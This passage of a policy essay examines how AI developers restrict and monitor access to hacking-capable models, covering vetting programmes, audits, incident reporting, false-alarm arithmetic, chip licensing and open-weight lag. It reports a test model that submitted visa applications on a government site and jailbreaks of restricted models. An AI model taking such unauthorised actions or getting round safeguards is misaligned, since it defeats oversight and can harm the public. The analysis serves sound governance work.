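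These priorities conflict in one place. The framework puts low-maturity critical actors in its first group for access, alongside keystone defenders, but it also strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet baseline standards of security and readiness. Many low-maturity actors would fail those standards, so the framework proposes reaching them through the vendors and security firms that already protect them.

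Four sample schemes put the pieces together:

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What they can do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Build products for power companies and similar operators, with early access and government support | Light customer checks |
| Dual-use authorisation | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers and academics | Write demonstration exploits, which the developer blocks for other users | Request filters, identity checks, closer logging |
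| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws before releasing software | Customer checks, secure login, possible removal of unneeded abilities such as biology |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Almost nobody directly | Receive the results of simulated state-level attacks on their own systems | Very strict identity checks and monitoring |

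The testing service lets defenders benefit from a model without using it themselves. But they have to give its operator access to sensitive systems, and if the operator is an intelligence agency, they may worry that it will exploit what it finds. The price could also exclude the defenders who need the service most. The framework is a proposal, and it includes the caveat that any particular level of restriction is hard to justify without more detailed models of likely attacks.

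### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme is closest to the rapid response force. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners in April 2026 as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. A year earlier, *Asymmetry by Design* had profiled six keystone defenders, all of which are on this list if the Linux Foundation is counted as Linux.

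Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use. It promised to donate another $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). The expansion added organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and many of the new members maintain code that other organisations rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations all have code where a successful attack could be catastrophic.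 Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

Anthropic did not name the newcomers, though a spokesperson told Dastin (2026) that they included government organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that they came from countries friendly to the United States, including France, India, Japan and South Korea.

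Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred participants are at most 0.1% of that number. The company therefore planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. But before the end of July, the administration was reportedly deciding who could join Glasswing.

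### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to a much wider group. It began as a pilot in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and by April was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, while Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits and attacking a client's network with permission.

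OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses two requests to show how the access levels differed in May. OpenAI first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit. OpenAI then asked the models to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised work, ran the exploit against a test service.

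These differences come from two layers of protection. Filters around the model screen requests, and OpenAI can switch them off for an approved account. The model itself is also trained to refuse requests, and OpenAI can change that only by training another version. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves its training unchanged. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

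OpenAI measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its filters and 2.0 percent through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test deliberately covers the riskiest work, so it is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday tasks such as analysing malware. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models. The filters may have caused many of those refusals on ordinary work.

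In OpenAI's own tests, the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. Applicants for Red are therefore asking mainly for permission, and only partly for a more skilled model.

The strongest models have gone to fewer people. In June, OpenAI limited an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's cyber scale. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the public got Astra with restrictions and that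 only a limited group of testers could use its full hacking ability.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says is trained to stay within the scope that a researcher sets (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). It went first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement (OpenAI, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*), so in practice there is now a level above Red.

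Checks are harder when users reach a model through another company's cloud platform, because the developer may see less of their work. It then depends more on having approved the right users in the first place. In April OpenAI warned that on such platforms it might see less of the user, the setting and the purpose, and that permissive models might carry limits. By August it was offering both tiers through Amazon's cloud (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

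### A public version and a restricted one

Anthropic similarly divided one model into a public version, Fable 5, and a restricted version, Mythos 5, so most people need no approval. But the public version still contains the restricted ability, which a jailbreak can unlock.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later, and within days the government had received Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, and the jailbreak was narrow, but these events suggest that a developer can easily be too confident about a public version.

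The export order that followed added nationality to what a company might have to check. Nationality is harder to establish than identity. The order did not cover permanent residents of the United States, and a French passport does not show whether its holder is one. A developer would also need her immigration documents, and would have to notice if her status changed. Commerce avoided this problem for Mythos 5 by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. By July the controls had been lifted, and the order no longer required Anthropic to separate foreign users from American ones.

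### Three applicants

The applicants in the following example are imaginary, and the results are an interpretation of the published criteria, not decisions by any company.

A large network equipment maker wants to check its router software before release. An independent security researcher wants to examine an open-source program that runs on many routers. A rural water utility with 4,000 customers and one part-time technician wants to know whether an outsider could reach its pumps.

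| Criterion | Equipment maker | Researcher | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Organisation | Pass: established company with a security team | Weak: no employer, but a record of reporting flaws | Pass: registered public body |
| Purpose | Pass: its own code | Pass for a copy on her own computer, fail for a stranger's live server | Pass for its own network |
| Security of its own accounts | Pass | Pass, with a hardware key | Fail: staff share one password |
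| Ability to act on the results | Pass | Pass: can report the flaw and suggest a patch | Fail: nobody to verify findings or install fixes |
| Harm from a successful attack | Very large | Large, through the program she studies | Severe but local |

The equipment maker would be a natural Glasswing partner and could also apply for Daybreak Red. The researcher would probably not fit Glasswing, because she maintains no critical code. She could get Daybreak Blue, and perhaps Red if OpenAI accepted her record in place of an employer's backing.

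The utility fares worst. Water companies are among Glasswing's partners, but an attack on this one would affect 4,000 people, not 100 million. It would also be ineligible for Daybreak because it uses a shared password. A few hardware keys would solve the password problem cheaply, but the utility would still have no one to install fixes.

How a developer combines the criteria can change the order of priority. One diagram in *Asymmetry by Design* gives a defender's level as maturity multiplied by criticality, without a numerical scale. On an invented scale of 1 to 10, the equipment maker might score 9 × 9 = 81, the researcher 8 × 3 = 24 and the utility 2 × 7 = 14. This puts the utility last, but the framework's text puts critical actors with low maturity ahead of researchers.

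But the utility may not need a restricted model. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that in 2020 Iranian attackers got into Israeli water systems through internet-exposed remote controls with weak login protection. An ordinary model could help the technician look for that kind of mistake, and a security company with Daybreak access could handle the harder work. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the company's *Daybreak*. Critical infrastructure operators can ask for a share, although OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that a request guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

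### Who should choose?

The developer knows its model best and can act quickly when it finds a new danger. But it also sells to some applicants and competes with others. Google, for instance, is both a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's main rivals. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a third party could run the approvals when a defender competes with the developer.

OpenAI argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and wanted automated checks to replace most individual judgements. Automated checks would suit the thousands of individuals in its lower tiers. The argument is less convincing for a model such as GPT-6 Cyber, where one wrong approval could lead to a great deal of harm. OpenAI itself started with a small group of users for that model.

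A government can run deeper background checks and may know which companies foreign spies are targeting. It could also protect developers from liability if they follow agreed rules, which *Asymmetry by Design* recommends because developers may otherwise hesitate to unlock risky capabilities. But officials can favour political allies, and an American agency has less reason to care about a hospital in Spain than about one in Ohio.

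An independent body could accredit a researcher once for every developer's programme. One user in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* reported being approved instantly for another programme, apparently Anthropic's, but refused by OpenAI. Shared accreditation would prevent such conflicting decisions. However, each mistake would do more harm, because a wrongly rejected researcher would have nowhere else to apply.

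A sensible arrangement would have the independent body verify people and organisations, and the developer decide which version of its model each category of user may use. The government could object to an applicant on security grounds if it gave its reasons to a reviewer with clearance. Defenders would still depend on a handful of companies. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that this dependence is unsafe because the models are expensive and hard to audit and access to them is uncertain. It recommends that defenders use open-weight models as well.

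### Public criteria and appeals

OpenAI has said that it wants clear and objective criteria. Some of its criteria meet that standard, such as the minimum age and the hardware key. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves the reviewer a lot of discretion. Anthropic has described the kind of organisation it selects but has not published a test that applicants could use to check whether they qualify.

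The main argument for secrecy is that criminals could tailor their applications to published criteria. This is a good reason to hide the signals that expose a forged document or a stolen account, but not the requirements themselves, because a criminal who knows that he needs a registered company and a clean record still has to obtain them. If the requirements were published, the water utility would also know to fix its password before applying. The case for keeping approved users' names secret is stronger, because *Asymmetry by Design* warns that these users become valuable targets for attackers.

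Rejected applicants have little recourse. OpenAI tells them to review the requirements and follow the instructions in their notice. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who lost approval after more than a month because of what OpenAI reportedly confirmed was a technical fault. The user had to verify again and was found ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* describes another user who lost access after one day without an explanation, although support passed that case to a specialist.

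These are complaints on a forum, so they do not show how often approvals go wrong, but they suggest that some users could not get a person to correct an automated decision. A private company also does not have to give users the notice that a federal agency normally must give a licence holder.

A fair appeals process could be quite simple. The company would give the general reason for a refusal, and someone who had not made the decision would review it by a fixed date. If the user lost access because of a fault in the company's own system, they could keep the lower tier during the review. If there were signs of a stolen account or an attack, the company could suspend access before hearing the appeal.

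## How licensed developers and users are monitored

Vetting takes place before an applicant has done anything with the model, so someone has to check afterwards whether developers and users behave as they promised. A developer must keep to the conditions of its licence, for example by protecting the model from theft and reporting accidents. A user must keep to the terms of access, for example by testing only systems they have permission to test. Developers and users need separate checks because either can break their rules while the other complies. For example, Heron's developer could meet every condition of its licence while a customer used the model to attack a stranger's server.

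### What developers report

The cheapest way to monitor a developer is to require it to report incidents. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

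Five months passed between the first application and the report. Part of such a delay may be the time a company takes to notice what its model did, which a reporting rule can't shorten. A developer that monitors its models poorly will also find fewer incidents to report, so a small number of reports is poor evidence of safety.

The White House responded within a day. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), told AI companies that they had to disclose and fix such incidents, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

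California's SB 53 is more precise, giving frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and the visa applications would probably not have counted because they hurt nobody. A licence condition would need a broader definition, since a harmless accident can show that a developer has lost track of what its model is doing.

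### What the SI Force can require

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Force on 4 October in a social media post. Its name follows an executive order he had signed a few days earlier, which required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists the vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

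Trump did not specify the task force's powers when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The group's planned work is mostly advisory. It adopted its charter on 15 October and is due to report within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027, on the technology's risks and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will also recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

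The SI Force's authority therefore seems to come from the president's power to direct the executive branch, which does not by itself allow a task force to fine a company. An agency with statutory powers would have to act, as the Commerce Department did in June. The FTC might also be able to act, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers. It has sued firms that broke their privacy promises, and it might try to sue a developer that publicly promised a safety audit and never had one. That would be a new use of the law, and a court might reject it.

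### Auditors by 31 December

An audit checks whether a company's controls work, so it can reveal problems that the company missed or preferred not to report. Six companies agreed to audits on 29 September, when executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

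- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

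The accord had no dates until the companies met the SI Force in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

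Oddly, an auditor hired in December might have to wait until the end of January for a standard to audit against, and the company being audited will write that standard. An accountant compares a company's books with rules that somebody else wrote. Under the accord, a company with weak standards could pass its audit more easily than one with demanding standards. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which should reduce this problem if they agree on strict ones. Under a licensing law, the regulator could write the standard itself and make passing the audit a condition of keeping the licence.

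### Evaluators inside the companies

External auditors may visit a company only occasionally. The legislation Dario Amodei outlined in November would also place evaluators inside frontier developers, where they could follow the work as it happens.

An outside tester usually receives a nearly finished model for a short time. An evaluator embedded in a company can also examine models that the company uses only internally, and can ask staff how they use those models. This would help monitor internal use, which a release licence alone does not cover.

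Suppose Heron's developer promises to log every internal use of the model but forgets one research team's computers. No test of the finished model would expose the omission, but an evaluator inside the company could find it by comparing the lists of computers that run Heron and computers that keep logs.

The company and the evaluator also have to agree on what the evaluator may publish. The company may want to remove confidential details or delay a report. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard would help people exploit it. But readers cannot judge whether a redaction was narrow without seeing what the company removed. Delays also make reports less useful when developers update their models often, because a report held back a few months may describe a version that customers no longer use. A licensing law could avoid most of this conflict by sending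 the full report to the regulator at once and letting the company edit only the public version.

Regulators already station examiners inside large banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they work for an agency that can punish it. An evaluator who works at an AI company by invitation has much less power, because the company could end the arrangement and the evaluator could do little more than write an unfavourable report. People who spend years inside one company may also come to share its assumptions, which is one reason American bank regulators rotate their lead examiners.

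### Following an approved user

None of these arrangements shows what a particular customer did last Tuesday. For that, the developer needs records of use.

When a security analyst at the hospital logs in to Heron with her hardware key, the developer's log records her account name, the time, her requests, Heron's answers and any programs it ran for her. Because the account belongs to one vetted person, an investigator can trace each request to her, which would be impossible if the whole team shared a password.

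An automated detector compares this activity with what the hospital said it would do. One night someone using the account asks Heron to run an exploit against a bank's server, and the detector raises an alarm. A human reviewer then reads the surrounding requests and calls the hospital at the number on its original application. The analyst may have mistyped an address, or someone may have stolen her key.

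While waiting for an answer, the developer can block the account from running exploits but still let it review code. If the hospital confirms a theft, the developer suspends the account and warns the bank. If someone at the hospital is responsible, the developer might withdraw the whole organisation's approval and give the evidence to the police.

Anthropic went through much of this sequence after it detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the company took ten days to establish the full extent of the operation, and meanwhile banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By the time it stopped the attackers, they had broken into a handful of their targets. Such monitoring can cut an attack short and help the victims, but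 it often takes effect only after the attack has begun.

### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 people are approved to use a model and 100 of them misuse it. A detector that catches 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 misusers and 999 people who did nothing wrong.

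| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate users | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 people flagged, about 8 percent, are misusers. The detector rarely makes mistakes, but legitimate users outnumber misusers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

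If the developer suspended everyone flagged, it would cut off 11 legitimate users for every misuser, and some of them might be repairing a hospital's network. Human review is therefore essential, but it is expensive. At half an hour each, 1,089 reviews would take about 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Repeated screening wrongly flags more legitimate users. If the developer runs the detector every month and its errors fall on legitimate users at random, it would wrongly flag about 11 percent of them at least once over a year, which is more than 11,000 people.

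A better detector would help a great deal. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so nearly half would be correct. But that rate may be hard to reach among security professionals, because someone testing a client's network with permission makes many of the same requests as an intruder. The difference is often a contract that the detector has no access to. Approved users could reduce false alarms by registering the systems they plan to test, although this would give the developer even more information about them.

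The same arithmetic applies to a duty to report suspicious users to the government. If the law punished developers for missed cases but not for needless reports, they would have a reason to pass on every alarm. American banks and other financial firms report suspicious transactions under a rule of this kind, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. A more useful rule would require a report only after a human reviewer found evidence of an attack on someone else's system.

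### What the logs reveal about defenders

Stored conversations are a modest privacy risk for most customers, but a security team's conversations can help an attacker break in. If the hospital uses Heron to examine its booking system, the log may contain the source code, the location of the missing length check, a working exploit and the date the hospital plans to install the patch. Anyone who steals the log can use the exploit until that date.

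The developer's servers would hold such records for every approved organisation, so one break-in could expose the weaknesses of hundreds of them. The network equipment maker from the earlier example would also be sending its unreleased router software to a firm that may compete with it or supply its competitors. If the log goes to a government agency during an investigation, the agency learns about flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed.

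These drawbacks may deter the defenders the access programme is meant to help. A water company's lawyers could reasonably decide that an unmonitored open-weight model on the company's own computers is safer than a stronger model whose developer keeps a copy of everything.

Developers can reduce the risk of stored logs being stolen or misused in several ways, but each makes investigation harder. Deleting logs after 30 days limits what a thief can steal, but if a bank discovers an attack two months later, the evidence is gone. Some developers let certain business customers opt out of storage, which leaves even less to investigate. A developer could also encrypt the contents of each log, require two senior employees to approve opening it, and notify the customer unless the customer is the suspect. This keeps the evidence and protects a customer such as a hospital from a curious or dishonest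 employee of the developer. It seems the best compromise for operators of critical infrastructure, as long as the automated detector can read requests as they arrive.

### Access through a contractor

People can gain access to a restricted model without belonging to an approved organisation. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published within about five weeks of the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. It gives no further details of how the group got in or what it did, so the incident is not evidence that anyone used Mythos in an attack.

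Vetting about 50 partners was not enough to control access. The way in was through one of the developer's suppliers, so even perfect monitoring of the partners' accounts would have missed the weak point. Large organisations routinely let contractors run their computer systems and answer their support calls, so a licence would have to cover those contractors explicitly. The developer could give each contractor's employee a separate account with a hardware key, limit the account to what the job requires and close it when the job ends. An auditor could then compare the list of active accounts with the list of people who still need them.

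The incident also doesn't fit clearly into either kind of compliance. The intruders broke terms of access they had never agreed to, and suspending them would have little effect because they were never approved. The regulator's main recourse would be against the developer, for failing to protect the model.

### Licence keys in AI chips

Logs and audits depend on the developer keeping honest records and letting auditors in. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss offline licensing, a more forceful proposal in which AI chips would work only while they held a valid licence. They suggest using it if future risks justify it, or with less trusted parties.

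In a simple version, the regulator issues a digital licence for a set amount of computation on one chip and signs it with a secret key. The chip can check the signature without contacting the regulator, which is why the licensing is called "offline". A protected meter inside the chip counts the operations it performs, and a second counter that only goes up prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

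If the regulator licenses 10,000 chips for 10^21 operations each, together they can perform 10^25 operations, roughly the amount used to train Heron. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use up its allowance in about 29 days. If the regulator had suspended the developer's training licence by then, it could decline to license more operations.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe related mechanisms that report what chips are doing. The table shows what a regulator could and could not learn from the hardware.

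| What the regulator wants to know | Could the chips show it? |
|---|---|
| How much computing a chip has done | Yes, with a protected meter |
| How many chips are working together | Yes, with encrypted connections between them |
| Whether a chip is still in the permitted country | Probably, with location verification |
| Whether a model can find software flaws | Only if someone also tests the model |
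| Whether a user has permission to attack a server | No |

The mechanisms might protect trade secrets better than ordinary inspections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove how much computing it had used, or let an auditor test a model, without handing over the weights. They also warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. For example, a regulator that can refuse to renew a chip's licence could shut down a data centre without good reason.

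Engineers would still have to make the chips resistant to tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, and compatible with the different ways developers connect them. New designs also take a long time to reach the market, and the regulator would not have this control over chips already sold without the mechanism.

More fundamentally, a licence key measures computing, which has become a weak guide to what a model can do. It would work best against a large unlicensed training run, because that needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks. It would do much less against a stolen copy of Heron, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and if a chip only counts operations, the count doesn't show whether it is running Heron or a weather forecast.

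## How long access restrictions can keep a capability scarce

Monitoring can catch an approved user who misuses Heron, but not someone who runs an equally capable model obtained elsewhere. Critics therefore argue that access restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, because other developers will eventually build models with the same ability and some will publish the weights. This is especially likely for hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working independently, so a laboratory that only wants to improve a model's programming also makes it better at hacking.

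Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this, because their case depends on how long a restriction keeps a capability scarce and whether defenders can do enough in that time.

### Three weeks after Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking ability in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company, in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

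Mythos Preview scored 73 percent in the AI Security Institute's first report on the model and 68.6 percent in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. A change in the set of tasks or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference between these figures, and Mythos Preview is close to GPT-5.5 on either one.

Anthropic's forecast may have failed because Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed. *How good is Mythos?* pools the public hacking tests and estimates that the model was about three weeks ahead of the trend set by earlier models. If so, a competitor could catch up just by improving at the usual pace. But the estimate is rough, and Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on the harder exploit-writing tests described earlier. In May the updated Mythos Preview also completed The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber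 capability advancing?*. OpenAI had probably caught up in finding flaws but not in exploiting them.

A second capable model does not immediately help criminals if its developer also restricts it, as OpenAI did with safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. But AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request in their test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. For an attacker as skilled as those researchers, the capability may have been scarce for less than a month.

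### Could smaller models already do it?

The security start-up Aisle argued that much of the capability had never been scarce. Fort says in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company gave small, cheap open-weight models the flawed code from Anthropic's showcase examples. The models recovered much of the same analysis. Most found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one found the flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

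Critics objected that Aisle had already isolated the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in a large program. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* added that the models raised many false alarms. They recognised the flaw in all 18 trials with flawed code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials with harmless code. Suppose three of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. At those rates, a model that checked every function would flag all three along with nearly 6,700 harmless ones, and somebody would still have to work out which flaws were real.

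Fort answers that a good system around the model can do this work by choosing where to look and checking each result. He also thinks that many adequate models searching everywhere will produce more findings than one brilliant model that has to guess where to search. Aisle has a commercial interest in this argument, but other evidence supports it. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos replicated some of Mythos's findings with a harness he built for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were both commercially available.

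These replications are much better evidence about finding flaws than about exploiting them. The Decoder notes that neither Aisle's report nor a second replication rules out that Mythos is better at building working exploits. A defender can often patch a flaw without a finished exploit, but an attacker needs one to break in, so restricting Mythos may have hindered attackers more than defenders.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

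Nobody can recall or monitor an open-weight model after its release. The time open-weight models take to match a restricted model is therefore the best general guide to how long the restriction can keep its capabilities scarce.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this lag by matching each open-weight model to a closed model that performs equally well and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of separate skills. Opus 4.6 had been released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer estimate, based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

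| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking ability of open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

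AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 partly repeated that jump within five months. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.1 percent Mythos Preview scored in April.

GLM-5.3 was weaker at exploiting flaws. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In ExploitGym, a six-hour test, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The older Mythos Preview better represents the capability withheld in April, and its published ExploitBench scores range from about 57 to 62 percent. GLM-5.3's score is close to that range, if the test set-ups are comparable.

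Epoch AI's index suggests a longer lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The index deserves more weight than two scores that Z.ai chose to publish, but an overall index can hide a particular skill in which a model has already caught up. A lag of about 180 days is a reasonable assumption for hacking as a whole, but it is probably too long for finding flaws.

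### What a head start is worth

Defenders cannot use the whole lag, because several things have to happen before a restricted model protects anyone:

useful head start = lag − (review + selecting users + finding flaws + fixing them + installing the fixes)

The lag here is the time from when the model is ready until attackers have an equally capable one. Suppose it lasts 180 days. In this example, the government reviews the model for 30 days before any trusted partner receives it, the developer takes 20 days to select and set up its partners, a partner takes 30 days to find a particular flaw, and the vendor takes 40 days to write and test a patch. These steps take 120 days, leaving 60 to install the patch. The installation times below are also assumptions.

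| Who installs the patch | Days to install | Useful head start |
|---|---|---|
| Home user with automatic updates | 5 | 55 days |
| Hospital that first tests patches on spare machines | 45 | 15 days |
| Water utility that waits for planned maintenance | 150 | −90 days |

The negative number means attackers would have the capability for 90 days before the utility was protected. Cancelling the government review would reduce this gap to 60 days, but so would letting partners start work during the review.

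The result depends heavily on the lag. At the lower end of AISI's estimate, about 120 days, the patch would be ready on the day attackers caught up, and nobody would have installed it yet. At the upper end, about 210 days, the hospital would have installed it 45 days before attackers caught up, but the utility would still be 60 days late.

The formula also leaves out a danger that begins when the vendor publishes its fix. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, and so does not need to match the restricted model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

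Installing patches slowly becomes more dangerous as defenders find more flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Browsers can update themselves within days, but a hospital scanner may not. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* says the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations on 1 December to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours. Exposing fewer systems particularly helps organisations that can't patch that fast, because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

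### Attackers who do not need the best model

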